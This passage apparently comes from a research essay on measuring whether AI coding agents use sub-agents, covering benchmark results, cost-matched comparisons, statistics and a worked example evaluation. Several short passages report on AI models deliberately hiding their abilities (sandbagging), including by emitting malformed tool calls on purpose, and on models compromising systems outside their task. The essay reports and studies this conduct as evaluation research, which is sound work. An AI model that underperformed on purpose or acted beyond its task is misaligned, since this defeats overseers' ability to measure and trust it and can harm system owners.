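Opus 5.5's income rose by 41 percent, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell by 78 percent. Their costs were 1.8 and 1.6 times as high, respectively. The researchers attribute the opposite results to how each agent divided the work.

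Working alone, GPT-6.1 Sol discarded the slow server it had been given and, within an hour, wrote a new one that split each layer's calculations across all four GPUs. When required to use sub-agents, it kept the original design, in which each GPU holds some of the layers and passes requests to the next. It started 18 sub-agents, assigned each a single setting or kernel (a low-level GPU routine) to improve, and barred them from using the GPUs by default. These small assignments produced patches to the existing server rather than a redesign. When one sub-agent advised that a rewrite would be "a new execution/cache/loader stack, not a safe flag change", the main agent dropped the idea.

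Coordination also took time away from experiments. About 28 percent of the main agent's tool calls went to managing sub-agents, and it completed 8 full-length test runs, compared with 21 when it worked alone. The sub-agents accounted for about two-thirds of the cost, but much of their output, including 81 files of notes, was never used in the server. The server built with sub-agents completed 209 requests, while the one GPT-6.1 Sol built alone completed 816.

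Opus 5.5 started only six sub-agents. It gave each one working on kernels or benchmarks its own GPU with a memory cap, and forbade most of them to start the server or stop other processes. The sub-agents could therefore test their own work while the main agent kept control of the server.

### How much the experiment can support

Each figure in the table comes from a single run on a single task. *Singularity-Bench* also ran both agents alone at other levels of reasoning effort, which gives some idea of how much single runs vary. More effort didn't reliably produce a better server. Opus 5.5 earned $11.07 at medium effort, $7.31 at high effort and $11.52 at maximum effort. The high-effort run stopped after 7.2 of its 12 hours, without using a technique for speeding up text generation that the medium-effort run had used.

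That weak run is the baseline for Opus 5.5's apparent gain from sub-agents. Working alone at medium effort, Opus 5.5 earned more than it did with sub-agents ($11.07 against $10.32), and the run cost about $11 less. The two runs used different effort settings, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives little reason to think that sub-agents were the best use of the extra money.

GPT-6.1 Sol's loss is also less certain than it looks. Working alone at lower effort levels, it earned between $1.55 and $6.29, so $2.09 is within the range of its solo results. The logs are stronger evidence than the scores because they link the poor design to how the agent delegated, but they can't show that it would delegate as badly in a second run.

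The experiment also went straight from making sub-agents available to requiring the agent to give them at least five tasks. An agent free to choose might have delegated one or two well-suited pieces and handled the server redesign itself. The results therefore measure the value of delegating to meet a quota, which may be lower than the value of delegating by choice.

GPT-6.1 Sol scored high working alone, but it seems to have been following a rule rather than judging that sub-agents wouldn't help. It kept reminding itself to use none unless asked, much like Codex's documented default. An agent can therefore get the best available result without sub-agents even if it never considered whether the task called for them.

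### A sentence that made agents delegate

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, tested a wording that falls between the two used in *Singularity-Bench*. They added a sentence beginning "Delegate independent parts of this task to Codex's native subagents when useful" to the task. The main agent could decide how many sub-agents to use and how to divide the work.

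With this sentence in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol delegated in every run on 60 randomly drawn tasks, typically starting 7 to 10 sub-agents. The researchers also ran it twice on each of 16 hard tasks, 10 of which were among the 60, with the sub-agent tool available but without the sentence. It never delegated in those runs. So when GPT-5.6 Sol starts no sub-agents in Codex, the prompt is the cause, at least on tasks like these.

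The same sentence didn't work on every model. Grok 4.6 and MiniMax-M3, running in Claude Code, never delegated on the two hard tasks where the researchers tried them.

Half of the 60 tasks came from NL2Repo, in which the agent builds a Python library from a written description. The other half came from ProgramBench, in which it rebuilds a program without seeing the code, but can run the original and compare the outputs. The score is the share of hidden tests that the result passes. Costs for the two newer models use GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, so differences between them reflect token use.

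| Model and benchmark | Score alone | Cost alone | Score with sub-agents | Cost with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, NL2Repo | 67.7 | $3.02 | 70.6 | $11.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ProgramBench | 76.2 | $5.69 | 77.4 | $18.32 |
| GPT-6 Sol, ProgramBench | 69.5 | $1.77 | 71.0 | $5.52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, ProgramBench | 79.5 | $5.50 | 84.2 | $14.30 |

Sub-agents added 1 to 5 points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. All four differences were positive, so the gain is probably real but small. Individual results are very noisy. Two GPT-5.6 Sol runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average, and repeating the comparison changed the sign of the gain on 10 of the 30 tasks. More than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's gain came from one task, on which it scored 13.0 alone and 87.7 with sub-agents.

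Delegation shortened the average NL2Repo run from 27 minutes to 19. After five minutes, the agents with sub-agents passed 47 percent of the tests, compared with 17 percent for agents working alone. A user in a hurry might be willing to pay for the faster results. On ProgramBench, sub-agents saved time only with GPT-6.1 Sol.

Lyu and colleagues also gave Opus 5.5 the same sentence in Claude Code on ten ProgramBench tasks. It started 4 to 13 sub-agents on four of the tasks, and on three of those it scored 13 to 19 points higher than when it worked alone. On each of the other six it started at most two, and its scores with and without permission to delegate were within 2 points of each other. These are single runs, but they suggest that Opus 5.5 delegated mostly where it helped.

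### Whether the gain needs sub-agents

A system with sub-agents usually uses more tokens, which often improves performance by itself. Lyu and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that token use alone explains 80 percent of the variation in its multi-agent research system's performance. They therefore looked for ways to give a single agent the same advantages with fewer tokens.

The researchers noticed that single agents tended to stop as soon as their own checks passed, even if those checks were narrow. One agent's tests for a database tool never connected to a database. For the 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, the researchers added a sentence to a single agent's prompt telling it to try out the original program's whole interface, record the results and check its own program against them.

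GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 56.4 alone. Sub-agents raised the average by 8.8 points and almost quadrupled the cost. The sentence about checking raised it by 6.7 points, about three-quarters as much, and increased the cost by 50 percent. The median gain was 4.9 points with sub-agents but only 1.3 with the sentence. Much of the sentence's average gain came from a few tasks, such as a database schema tool on which the score rose from 47 to 75, close to the 77 that the model reached with sub-agents.

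GPT-6.1 Sol scored 73.5 alone on the same 16 tasks. Sub-agents raised its score by 2.8 points, and the sentence about checking lowered it by 1.5, perhaps because this model already checks its work for longer. The researchers conclude that sub-agents help less as models improve, but their other results make this less clear. On the ten hard tasks in the random sample, all among these 16, the median gain from sub-agents rose from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4 points across the three model generations.

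To remove early stopping as an explanation, Lyu and colleagues also told agents to keep working each time they tried to finish, on three hard tasks. Single agents could work for up to 20 hours. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the results at equal cost differed by task:

- On delta, a tool for viewing differences between files, the agents with sub-agents finished clearly ahead.
- On lightningcss, which shortens style sheets for websites, the difference was within the normal variation between runs.
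- On solar, a compiler, the single agent finished ahead.

The delta result is the best evidence that sub-agents can provide something a single agent can't easily get otherwise. Clearing the single agent's conversation every three hours, to give it a fresh context like a sub-agent's, didn't close the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling a single agent to divide its program into modules, without giving it sub-agents, accounted for at most a quarter of the lead after four hours. The researchers suspect that code structure explains much of the rest, because the single agent had written all 7,728 lines in one file, while the sub-agents' code was in 22 files. But delta is only one task, with one long run per setup.

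### What gets lost between agents

Delegation can also lower scores when it costs nothing extra. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested it on questions that seem ideal for sub-agents, such as the release years of five unrelated books. In one setup, a single agent searched the web for all the items. In the second, a main agent had to delegate each item to a sub-agent, and in the third, it could choose between delegating and answering from memory. The researchers tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open-weight models on four kinds of facts, some from before and some from after the models' training data ended.

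Required and optional delegation were each compared with the single agent 32 times. Required delegation was less accurate in 21 comparisons, more accurate in 10 and tied in one. Optional delegation did slightly worse, with 22 losses, 7 wins and 3 ties. On facts from before the cutoff, required delegation matched the single agent's average accuracy of 77 percent. On later facts it averaged 66 percent, compared with 75 for the single agent. A smaller search budget can't explain this gap, because the sub-agents together could make up to twice as many searches as the single agent.

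The errors often began in the main agent's brief to its sub-agent. When GPT-5 was asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, it told a sub-agent to find the release year of a song with that title. The sub-agent correctly reported 2015, and the final answer was wrong. A single agent that makes a bad guess like this sees the search results itself and may notice the mistake. Main agents also didn't see their sub-agents' failed searches. When a website blocked access, single agents answered 73 percent of the affected items correctly, compared with 54 percent for agents required to delegate.

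These results may not hold for today's coding agents. The models are from 2025, and a prompt with four or five items fills only a small part of a context window. The main agents also had no web search, so when delegation was optional, they could only delegate or answer from memory. In Claude Code or Codex, a main agent that doesn't delegate can do the research itself.

Agents that divide up a programming task can also leave necessary work undone. When Lyu and colleagues had agents build an interpreter for the programming language Lua, the main agent wrote the core and nine sub-agents each wrote one standard library. A single agent passed 76 tests that the multi-agent version failed. Of those, 69 needed a connection between the core and the libraries that no agent had been assigned to write.

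### Predicting when delegation will help

Kim, Gu and colleagues, in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, looked for a general rule for when adding agents helps. They compared 260 configurations across six benchmarks, five ways of organizing agents and three model families, with the same prompts, tools and computing budgets. The best predictor was how well a single agent did alone. Above a certain level of performance, adding agents was unlikely to help. This threshold correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 94 percent of the configurations the researchers used to check it, all from two coding benchmarks.

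They present the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a setup, not a universal law, which seems right. Their full model picked the best way of organizing agents in 87 percent of new configurations but explained only about 37 percent of the variation in performance, so it is much better at choosing a setup than at estimating how much the setup will help.

The other studies partly support the rule. In Stojanovska and colleagues' experiment, Qwen, usually the weakest model when working alone, did better when required to delegate in six of eight comparisons, while GPT-5, the strongest, had the largest losses. The delta result shows that task structure also matters.

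In APEX-Accounting, agents delegated often, but the benefits were hard to find. Benchek and colleagues found that the harness with sub-agents raised scores by only 1.2 points on average. Even this gain may not come from sub-agents, because the harness also blocked repeated tool calls and made other changes. The gain may be small because the sub-agents could only read files, which would mainly help with finding information, while 59 to 79 percent of failures in the three best models were reasoning errors.

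### A comparison at equal cost

Before calling a zero a failure, an evaluator should compare delegation with a single agent that has the same budget. For a budget *b*, the quantity of interest is:

Gain at equal cost = (average score with sub-agents at cost *b*) − (average score alone at cost *b*)

The agent loses something by working alone only if this gain is positive at a budget that somebody would actually spend.

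To compare the two at equal cost, it is fairer to let the run with sub-agents finish and give the single agent the same total to spend than to cut off the run with sub-agents when it has spent as much as the single agent. The cutoff makes delegation look worse than it is. On ProgramBench, after spending $3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.6 alone and 0.0 with sub-agents, but nobody would stop the work at that point, because no test can pass until the main agent connects the separate parts.

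A single agent often stops before it has used that much, so the evaluator has to give it a useful way to continue. The evidence above suggests several options, including asking it to check its work more widely, restarting it with a fresh context and raising its reasoning effort. The evaluator should use practice tasks to choose one, because trying them all in the final comparison and keeping the best result would favor the single agent.

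The cost of delegating has to include everything the sub-agents use. Token counts can mislead because providers charge different prices for different kinds of tokens. At the prices Lyu and colleagues used for GPT-5.6 Sol, input that the provider has recently processed and stored costs a tenth as much as new input, and output costs five times as much as new input. When a single agent rereads its own conversation, the input is mostly charged at the stored price, but when several sub-agents open the same files, each may be charged the new-input price. Using a smaller model for the sub-agents doesn't necessarily make delegating cheaper than working alone. GPT-5.6 Sol cost more when it delegated to the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna than when it worked alone, and it scored lower on both benchmarks.

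Small gains also take many tasks to detect. If two runs of the same setup differ by 7 points on average, the standard deviation of a single run is about 6 points, assuming the scores follow a normal distribution. With one run per condition on each of 30 tasks, the standard error of the gain is then about 1.6 points, so the evaluator would miss a true gain of 3 points about half the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take about 67 tasks, or more if the benefit varies from task to task. *Singularity-Bench* has only one pair of runs per agent, so it could detect only a very large effect.

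GPT-5.6 Sol's failure to delegate in Codex comes from its instructions, whether or not delegating would improve its results. On most of the tasks that Lyu and colleagues tried, those instructions save a good deal of money but lower scores by a few points. The case for delegation is stronger on OverclaimBench, where reviews were more thorough when sub-agents were required. A single agent with the same budget and an instruction to keep reading might have closed some of that gap.

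Comparing agents at equal cost doesn't suit every purpose. A safety evaluator who wants to know the most an agent could do has to consider attackers willing to overspend. The longest delta run with sub-agents cost $1,201 and finished 16 points ahead of a single agent that had spent $260. That difference matters to someone who cares only about the final result, even though working alone cost less.

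## From results to conclusions: a worked example

In this hypothetical example, an evaluator runs a coding agent once on each of a benchmark's 200 tasks, and the agent never uses a sub-agent. All the numbers are invented, but a real test would follow the same steps.

The evaluator looks through the text that the harness sends to the model and finds the sentence "Do not use sub-agents unless the user asks." None of the tasks asks for them. To find out whether this sentence explains the zero count, the evaluator selects 40 tasks that divide into independent parts. Each task then runs three times under each of four conditions:

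- **Original prompt.** The system prompt stays as it was.
- **Prohibition removed.** The evaluator deletes the sentence.
- **Hint.** The evaluator deletes the sentence and adds "Sub-agents are useful for work that splits into separate parts."
- **Requirement.** The evaluator deletes the sentence and adds "Give at least one part of this task to a sub-agent."

That makes 480 runs, 120 per condition. The hint and requirement conditions each add one sentence to the prompt used in the prohibition-removed condition, so the added sentence is the only intended cause of any difference in delegation.

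Before starting the test, the evaluator writes down what each result would mean. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) does this for software that reminds coding agents of existing programs so that they don't build them again. The developers planned to switch off the reminders for 14 days. They would conclude that the reminders work if agents started at least two duplicate programs during those days and fewer in the previous 14, at a similar workload. They would conclude that the reminders don't work if there were no duplicates despite at least five occasions for a reminder, and would call any other result inconclusive. Allowing for an inconclusive result is sensible, but five occasions are too few, because even if one missing reminder in five led to a duplicate, there would be a 33 percent chance of seeing none in five occasions.

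In the invented experiment, a prompt change counts as having an effect if at least six tasks go from no delegation to some and none go the other way, which is enough for a significant result in the sign test. If fewer than 108 of the 120 runs that require delegation contain a sub-agent, the evaluator will examine the failed calls before drawing conclusions about the other conditions.

### Four possible results

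The table gives the number of runs, out of 120, that contain at least one sub-agent.

| Original prompt | Prohibition removed | Hint | Requirement | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 60 | 120 | The prohibition caused the zero |
| 0 | 0 | 48 | 119 | The model can delegate but needs a cue |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 118 | The model complies when told to delegate but doesn't respond to this hint |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 9, with malformed calls in most other runs | The model's ability or the interface is in doubt |

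Deleting one sentence from the prompt raised the number of runs in which the agent delegated from 0 to 54 out of 120, so the prompt caused the failure to delegate. With three runs per task, the 54 runs must come from at least 18 tasks, which gives *p* = 0.000008 or less. Adding the hint raised the count to 60, a difference of 5 percentage points with a margin of error of about 13, so it's unclear whether the hint had any effect of its own. The 45 percent delegation rate without the hint applies only to tasks that divide well. If the agent never delegates on the other 160 tasks, its rate across the benchmark is 9 percent.

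The result also doesn't show that the agent should delegate. That would require comparing runs with and without delegation at equal cost. A prompt that fixes part of the problem may still not make delegation worthwhile. When Stojanovska and colleagues told agents to report failed searches explicitly, GPT-5's accuracy with optional delegation rose from 43 to 51 percent on GDP questions, but a single agent scored 89 percent.

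The agent delegated in 0, 0, 48 and 119 runs across the four conditions. Deleting the prohibition wasn't enough, but the hint led the agent to delegate in 40 percent of runs. The original failure to delegate came from the prompt, because a reasonable change in wording fixed it. It is unclear whether the prohibition mattered, since the hint was never tested alongside it. A fifth condition with both the prohibition and the hint would settle this. If the agent delegated about as often there, the prohibition was harmless and the prompt only lacked guidance. If it never delegated, both the prohibition and the lack of guidance prevented delegation.

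The counts of 0, 0, 0 and 118 show that the model can start sub-agents in this harness and that deleting the prohibition made no visible difference. The 118 runs show that the model delegates when ordered to, which is different from deciding to delegate. *Position* (2026), a study of AI agents that do simulated science, draws the same distinction. Its agents relied on a particular measure in none of five runs with one prompt and in all five with another. Because the second prompt supplied the formula and the reason for using it, the paper treats the five successes as evidence of execution only.

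The evaluator would next try paraphrases of the hint and stronger encouragement to delegate. *Singularity-Bench* does not include this step, so its results fit both a model that needs a cue to delegate and one that delegates only when ordered to.

**0, 0, 0 and 9.** The malformed calls show that the model tried to delegate and usually failed. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Nine successes in 120 runs don't meet that standard, but the interface could be at fault. Anthropic describes a fault of this kind in Opus 5, which occasionally writes a tool call into its ordinary text when thinking is disabled. The call never runs, the turn ends normally, and the text stays in the conversation and affects later turns.

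The evaluator could turn thinking on, add a sample call to the prompt or try another harness. If the count then rises to nearly 120, the interface was the problem. The evaluator should also search the other three conditions for malformed calls. If they are common under the hint, the model was trying to delegate there too, and the count of zero under the hint isn't evidence of a weak disposition to delegate.

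If none of these changes helps, the model may still have the ability. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to hide abilities and then tried to recover them. On a code-writing task, only further training recovered the ability in their most resistant models.

### How much 0 of 120 rules out

Suppose the result was 0, 0, 0 and 118. The upper limit on the delegation rate with the hint is 2.5 percent if the 120 runs are independent. It is 7.2 percent if the three runs of each task always turn out the same way, so that each task counts only once, and roughly 3.9 percent if runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.3.

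Adding the 120 runs from the prohibition-removed condition lowers the first limit to 1.2 percent, but that limit then applies to the average rate under the two prompts. The second limit does not change, because the added runs use the same 40 tasks.

The choice of limit matters most when the evaluator wants to claim that the rate is below some threshold. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat such claims as hypothesis tests. With a threshold of 5 percent, 0 delegations in 120 runs supports the claim if the runs are independent. If each task counts once, the evaluator would need 59 tasks without any delegation, more than this experiment has. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to show that a capability was absent at the thresholds their policy claims implied. They also describe a test that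 checks the results as they come in, which needs up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

### Why failed prompts prove less than successful ones

A single run in which a sub-agent is used refutes the claim that a model never delegates, as long as the detector is right and the model made the call, but no number of runs without one can prove the claim. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make this point about capabilities in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, where they explain that a success shows a system can do at least that much, but a failure doesn't show the limit of what it can do. The textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety center, extends the point to behavior, since a negative result may only mean that the evaluator failed to bring the behavior out.

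Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove a version of this mathematically in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*. To apply their argument to prompts, suppose there are a million possible prompts in a fixed order, and an agent delegates only under a block of 100 of them, somewhere in the list. An evaluator who tries 2,000 prompts has at most about a 20 percent chance of hitting the block. Otherwise, the results are all zeros, exactly as they would be for an agent that never delegates, so whatever the evaluator concludes from them will be wrong about one of the two agents.

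The proof covers simple logical circuits, though Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks. It also describes a worst case, whereas real evaluators try the most promising prompts first. Wu and colleagues note that tests can prove much more when the possible behaviors have a known structure. For instance, if stronger encouragement never led to less delegation, an agent that ignored the strongest prompt would ignore all the milder ones too. But models don't reliably work this way. In *DMAIC-Bench*, DeepSeek V4 Pro hardly responded to permission to stop early but did respond to a statement of the rules for a valid analysis.

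A model could in principle hide its abilities by producing malformed calls on purpose, and its logs would look like those of a model that can't do better. Mahran (2026) proves in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that no test of behavior alone can expose a model that exactly imitates a weaker one. Mahran concludes that a safety case based only on behavior has to assume that the model cooperates with the test.

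### Is "disposition or prompt" a false choice?

One objection is that the whole experiment rests on a confused question, namely whether a zero comes from the model's disposition or from its prompt. A model does nothing until it receives some text, so it always acts under some prompt. Removing the system prompt wouldn't help, since an empty prompt is just another condition.

There is good evidence that a model's behavior depends heavily on the text and software around it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2 percent in one harness and 12 percent in another. It also cites an OpenAI evaluation of how often models compromise computer systems outside their task. OpenAI reported that the rate could be more than 100 times lower under its production harness and system prompt than in its research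 setup.

Some studies have estimated how much of the variation comes from prompts. *EigenBench* (2025) combined five models with five instructions about character, such as "utilitarian" and "corporate". The instructions explained 79 percent of the variance in its scores for value alignment, and the models 21 percent. In *Stable Personas* (2026), where models played characters with different intensities of a trait, the assigned character explained 92 percent of the variance in the models' descriptions of themselves, and the choice of model 0.3 percent.

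But these percentages depend on which prompts the researchers compared. They chose characters that were meant to differ, so it isn't surprising that the characters explained most of the variance. In *Stable Personas*, different prompt designs for the same characters explained only 0.5 percent of the variance. A study that compared very similar characters would have attributed a larger share to the models.

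Philosophers have dealt with a similar problem about fragility. A glass always falls from some height onto some surface, but we can still call it fragile. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, propose that an object is disposed to break when dropped if it would break in a suitable proportion of the ways it could be dropped. They imagine a concrete block that shatters only if it lands on one corner at exactly the right angle and with exactly the right force. The block isn't fragile, because it would survive nearly every other fall. Likewise, surviving one peculiar fall wouldn't stop a crystal glass from being fragile.

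Vetter adds a case involving chance in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* Suppose a plate has a 99 percent chance of breaking however it falls. If a way of falling counted only when the plate was certain to break, none would count, and the plate wouldn't be fragile. Vetter therefore counts individual outcomes instead. For an agent, this means counting runs, so a prompt under which it delegates 45 percent of the time enters the average as 45 percent rather than zero.

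On this account, a disposition to delegate is a rate of delegation over a stated range of prompts. An agent that delegates only under one strange prompt therefore isn't disposed to delegate, and a zero under one prompt doesn't show that an agent lacks the disposition. In the invented experiment, two agents with the same zero under the original prompt can have very different dispositions. An agent with counts of 0, 54, 60 and 120 delegates in about half of its runs once the prohibition is removed. One with counts of 0, 0, 0 and 118 rarely or never delegates under either of the prompts that leave it a choice. The distinction between the prompt's effect and the agent's disposition is therefore useful, even though every run had a prompt.

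A finite test can also measure such a rate. If the evaluator randomly draws a prompt from the stated range and a task for every run, a result of 0 in 120 runs puts an upper limit of 2.5 percent on the average rate, however the model works internally. Wu and colleagues show that claims about each individual prompt can need far more data. When the prompts have nothing in common, the number of runs must grow in proportion to the number of prompts.

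The objection does expose a real weakness, because somebody has to choose the range. If the counts are 0, 0, 48 and 119, a range with equal numbers of silent prompts and hints gives a rate of 20 percent, while one with four hints for every silent prompt gives 32 percent. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) warn in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that a single score for a tendency depends on the mix of situations in the test, and can reflect ability as well as the tendency when some situations are harder than others. This is another reason to report each wording separately, and any average needs to be reported with its range.

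Their results also support the idea that dispositions are worth measuring. They used prompts to push six model families toward or away from tendencies such as risk aversion, then estimated the strength of each tendency from one set of questions. The estimates predicted the models' behavior on other tasks, and predictions were better when the estimates were combined with measures of ability than when either was used alone. An evaluator could check a delegation rate the same way, by estimating it with some neutral wordings and testing whether it predicts the results with other neutral wordings.

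### Reporting the result

A reader can judge the result only if the evaluator describes the setup in enough detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, calls for at least a brief description of the prompts, tools, scaffolding, sampling settings and resource limits. A report on a delegation test needs the exact text of the prompts, not just a brief description, because a single sentence can change the count from 0 to 54.

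A version number doesn't fully identify the harness, because developers can change its prompts and limits. Gertler and colleagues recommend recording the harness component by component, listing permissions separately from the sandbox that limits what the agent's code can reach. They also recommend recording changes during a run, since some agents can edit their own tools and instructions.

The wording of the conclusion can also go beyond the results. "Started no sub-agents" describes what happened, while "refused to delegate" or "prefers to work alone" adds a motive that the counts can't establish. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming by AI systems with earlier attempts to teach apes language, urges researchers to use proper controls and avoid unwarranted mentalistic language.

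For counts of 0, 0, 0 and 118, the evaluator could write:

Model M (snapshot of November 3, 2026) ran in Harness H, version 2.4, at high reasoning effort, with a limit of two hours per run. The test used 40 tasks from a 200-task coding benchmark, chosen in advance because they divide into independent parts. Each task ran three times under each of four system prompts, for 120 runs per prompt. The agent started no sub-agents under the original prompt, which prohibits them unless the user asks. It also started none when that prohibition was deleted, or when the hint "Sub-agents are useful for work that splits into separate parts" was added. When the prompt required a sub-agent, the agent started at least one in 118 of 120 runs. For each of the three prompts that produced no sub-agents, the 95 percent upper limit on the delegation rate is 2.5 percent if runs are independent and 7.2 percent if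 each task counts once. Model M can therefore start sub-agents in this harness, but it rarely or never did so on these tasks unless the prompt required it, and removing the prohibition alone did not change that. The test did not cover other hints, other harnesses or tasks that are hard to divide, and it did not measure whether sub-agents would improve the agent's work. The full prompts, harness settings and logs accompany this report.
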